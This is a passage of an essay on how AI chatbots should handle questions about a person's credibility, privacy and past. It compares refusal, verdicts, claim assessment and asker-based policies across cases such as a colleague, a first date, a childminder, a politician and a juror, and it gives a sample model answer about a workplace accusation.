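A policy based on who is asking could let a chatbot help an editor examine a source's past fabrications but refuse to help an employer examine Reyes's diagnosis. But a chatbot usually can't check who is asking, and a real victim of abuse may have no way to prove it. Questioning everyone about their motives would also annoy most users, and OpenAI instructs its models not to do it when deciding whether to refuse.

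The policy works better for roles that lead to a more restrictive answer. A stalker may pretend to be frightened to get information, but hardly anyone has a reason to pretend to be a juror. A model can therefore accept a claimed role that calls for more caution, and be slower to accept one that would give the user more information about someone. An employer could still evade the restriction by not mentioning that it is Reyes's employer. A company that sells an AI tool to personnel departments can prevent this by building the restriction into the tool.

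### Five cases

The table compares four of the policies. It omits name blocks, which would affect these cases only if the subject's name were on the block list. The politician is the most likely to be on it, and is also the person voters most need to ask about.

| Case | Refuse every question | Verdict with a disclaimer | Claim assessment | Vary by asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes's colleague | He keeps his suspicions. | He may repeat the verdict at work. | He learns how to get the invoices checked. | He gets help, but her employer faces stricter limits. |
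| A first date | She gets no help before they meet. | It may falsely reassure or alarm her. | She can check what her date has told her. | A stalker can claim to be frightened. |
| A childminder with a relevant conviction | The parent may never learn of it. | A label may hide what the crime was. | It helps if the policy counts safety as well as truthfulness. | A parent gets more than a curious neighbour, but either can lie. |
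| A politician's false statements | Voters lose access to a public record. | "Liar" may go further than the record does. | Voters see each statement and the evidence against it. | Everyone should get the same answer. |
| A juror asking about a witness | The trial is protected. | It could undermine the trial. | It is improper too. | The trial is protected if the juror admits to being one. |

Suppose a woman is due to meet a man who says he is a nurse. She can look for his name in a public register of nurses, and a model can show her how. It shouldn't give her his home address or his relatives' names, which would be far more useful to a stalker than to her. Finding him on the register wouldn't show that he is safe, and neither would a clean criminal record, since many victims never report violence. She should meet him in a public place and tell a friend where she is going, whatever the search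 finds.

The childminder was convicted of child neglect four years ago. Like the babysitter's drink-driving, the conviction bears on safety more than on truthfulness. A model that finds the conviction in a reliable source should check that the record is hers, then give the offence and the date. It needn't mention her divorce or call her untrustworthy. In England, most people who are paid to look after young children in their own homes must register with the inspectorate Ofsted or with an agency, so the parent should also ask for proof of registration.

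For the politician, a model should list the false statements, cite the evidence and mention any corrections. It should be careful with percentages, because fact-checkers tend to choose statements that look doubtful. If they examined 30 of a minister's statements and found 18 false, that doesn't mean 60% of what she says is false. A false statement also doesn't show that she lied. Repeating a figure after officials had publicly corrected it would be better evidence that she knew it was false.

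The model should refuse to answer the juror. In England and Wales it is a crime for jurors to research their case, and American judges routinely forbid it. A chatbot might mention a conviction that the judge had excluded, and neither side would know to respond. The model should tell the juror to put any question to the judge. It should give the same answer about every witness, so that a refusal doesn't suggest there is something to find. If the juror doesn't mention being on a jury, the model may have no way of knowing.

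### An answer for Reyes's colleague

A full claim assessment for the colleague might read:

> I can't tell whether Dana Reyes is right, because nothing you've told me is about the invoices themselves, but her accusation is a good enough reason to check them. I'd start by finding out which invoices she means and what she noticed. Someone who doesn't report to the manager should then compare each one with the purchase order, delivery record and payment, and look for repeated invoice numbers and suppliers whose bank details have changed. If they call a supplier, they should use a number your company already had, not the one on the invoice. An internal auditor or fraud hotline, if you have one, is the best place to take this. Until someone has checked, I wouldn't confront the manager or spread the accusation around the office. I'd also set aside the three things you've heard about her. You don't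 know when she was in hospital or whether she was ill when she looked at the invoices, and many people with bipolar disorder are well for years at a time. Her health is also private, so I'd ask you not to pass it on. The earlier complaint closed without a finding, so you can't tell from it who was right, and being "difficult" with people doesn't mean she can't read an invoice. She's probably right if the goods never arrived or the money went to an account connected to the manager. She's probably wrong if the suppliers and delivery records confirm the orders, though she may have made an honest mistake, since a repeated number could just be a bill that someone sent twice. Her past would matter more if there were proof that she had invented an accusation before, but I'd still trust the records over her past.

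This answer discusses the hospital stay because the colleague brought it up, and ignoring it would leave his suspicion in place. Wegner's results suggest that even a denial can leave a bad impression, so a model should address only the rumours that the asker has already mentioned. If the colleague had asked only about the invoices, a reassuring remark about Reyes's mental health would have given him a new doubt.

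The two-sided test for sycophancy would work here too. The model should recommend the same checks whether the manager asks about Reyes or Reyes asks about the manager. If it tells the manager that Reyes's history is a warning sign, it is still judging her credibility.

### The objection each position still faces

The sister has to choose between her two brothers even though neither wrote the loan down, as defenders of verdicts rightly point out, but they can't tell her how often an AI system would side with the wrong brother. If one brother's account contradicts itself, the system can point that out without giving a verdict. If neither account does, and neither brother has a history of fraud, the system has little basis for an opinion. Saying so may disappoint her, but it is better than giving her a guess she might mistake for knowledge.

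Defenders of refusal have no good reply to the parent. The childminder has an interest in not being judged by a machine, but it doesn't outweigh a toddler's safety. If they made an exception for the childminder's conviction, they would need a way to decide which other convictions count, and their position would then be close to limited judgment.

Limited judgment is hard to get right because someone has to list what counts. Simon-Kerr argues that courts, which have had centuries to do this, still confuse honesty with social standing. A developer's list would apply to millions of conversations, and people like Reyes would have no way to appeal. A model might also let her hospital stay influence its answer even if the list excluded it. The colleague could argue with an openly stated verdict, but he would have no reason to question an influence he couldn't see.
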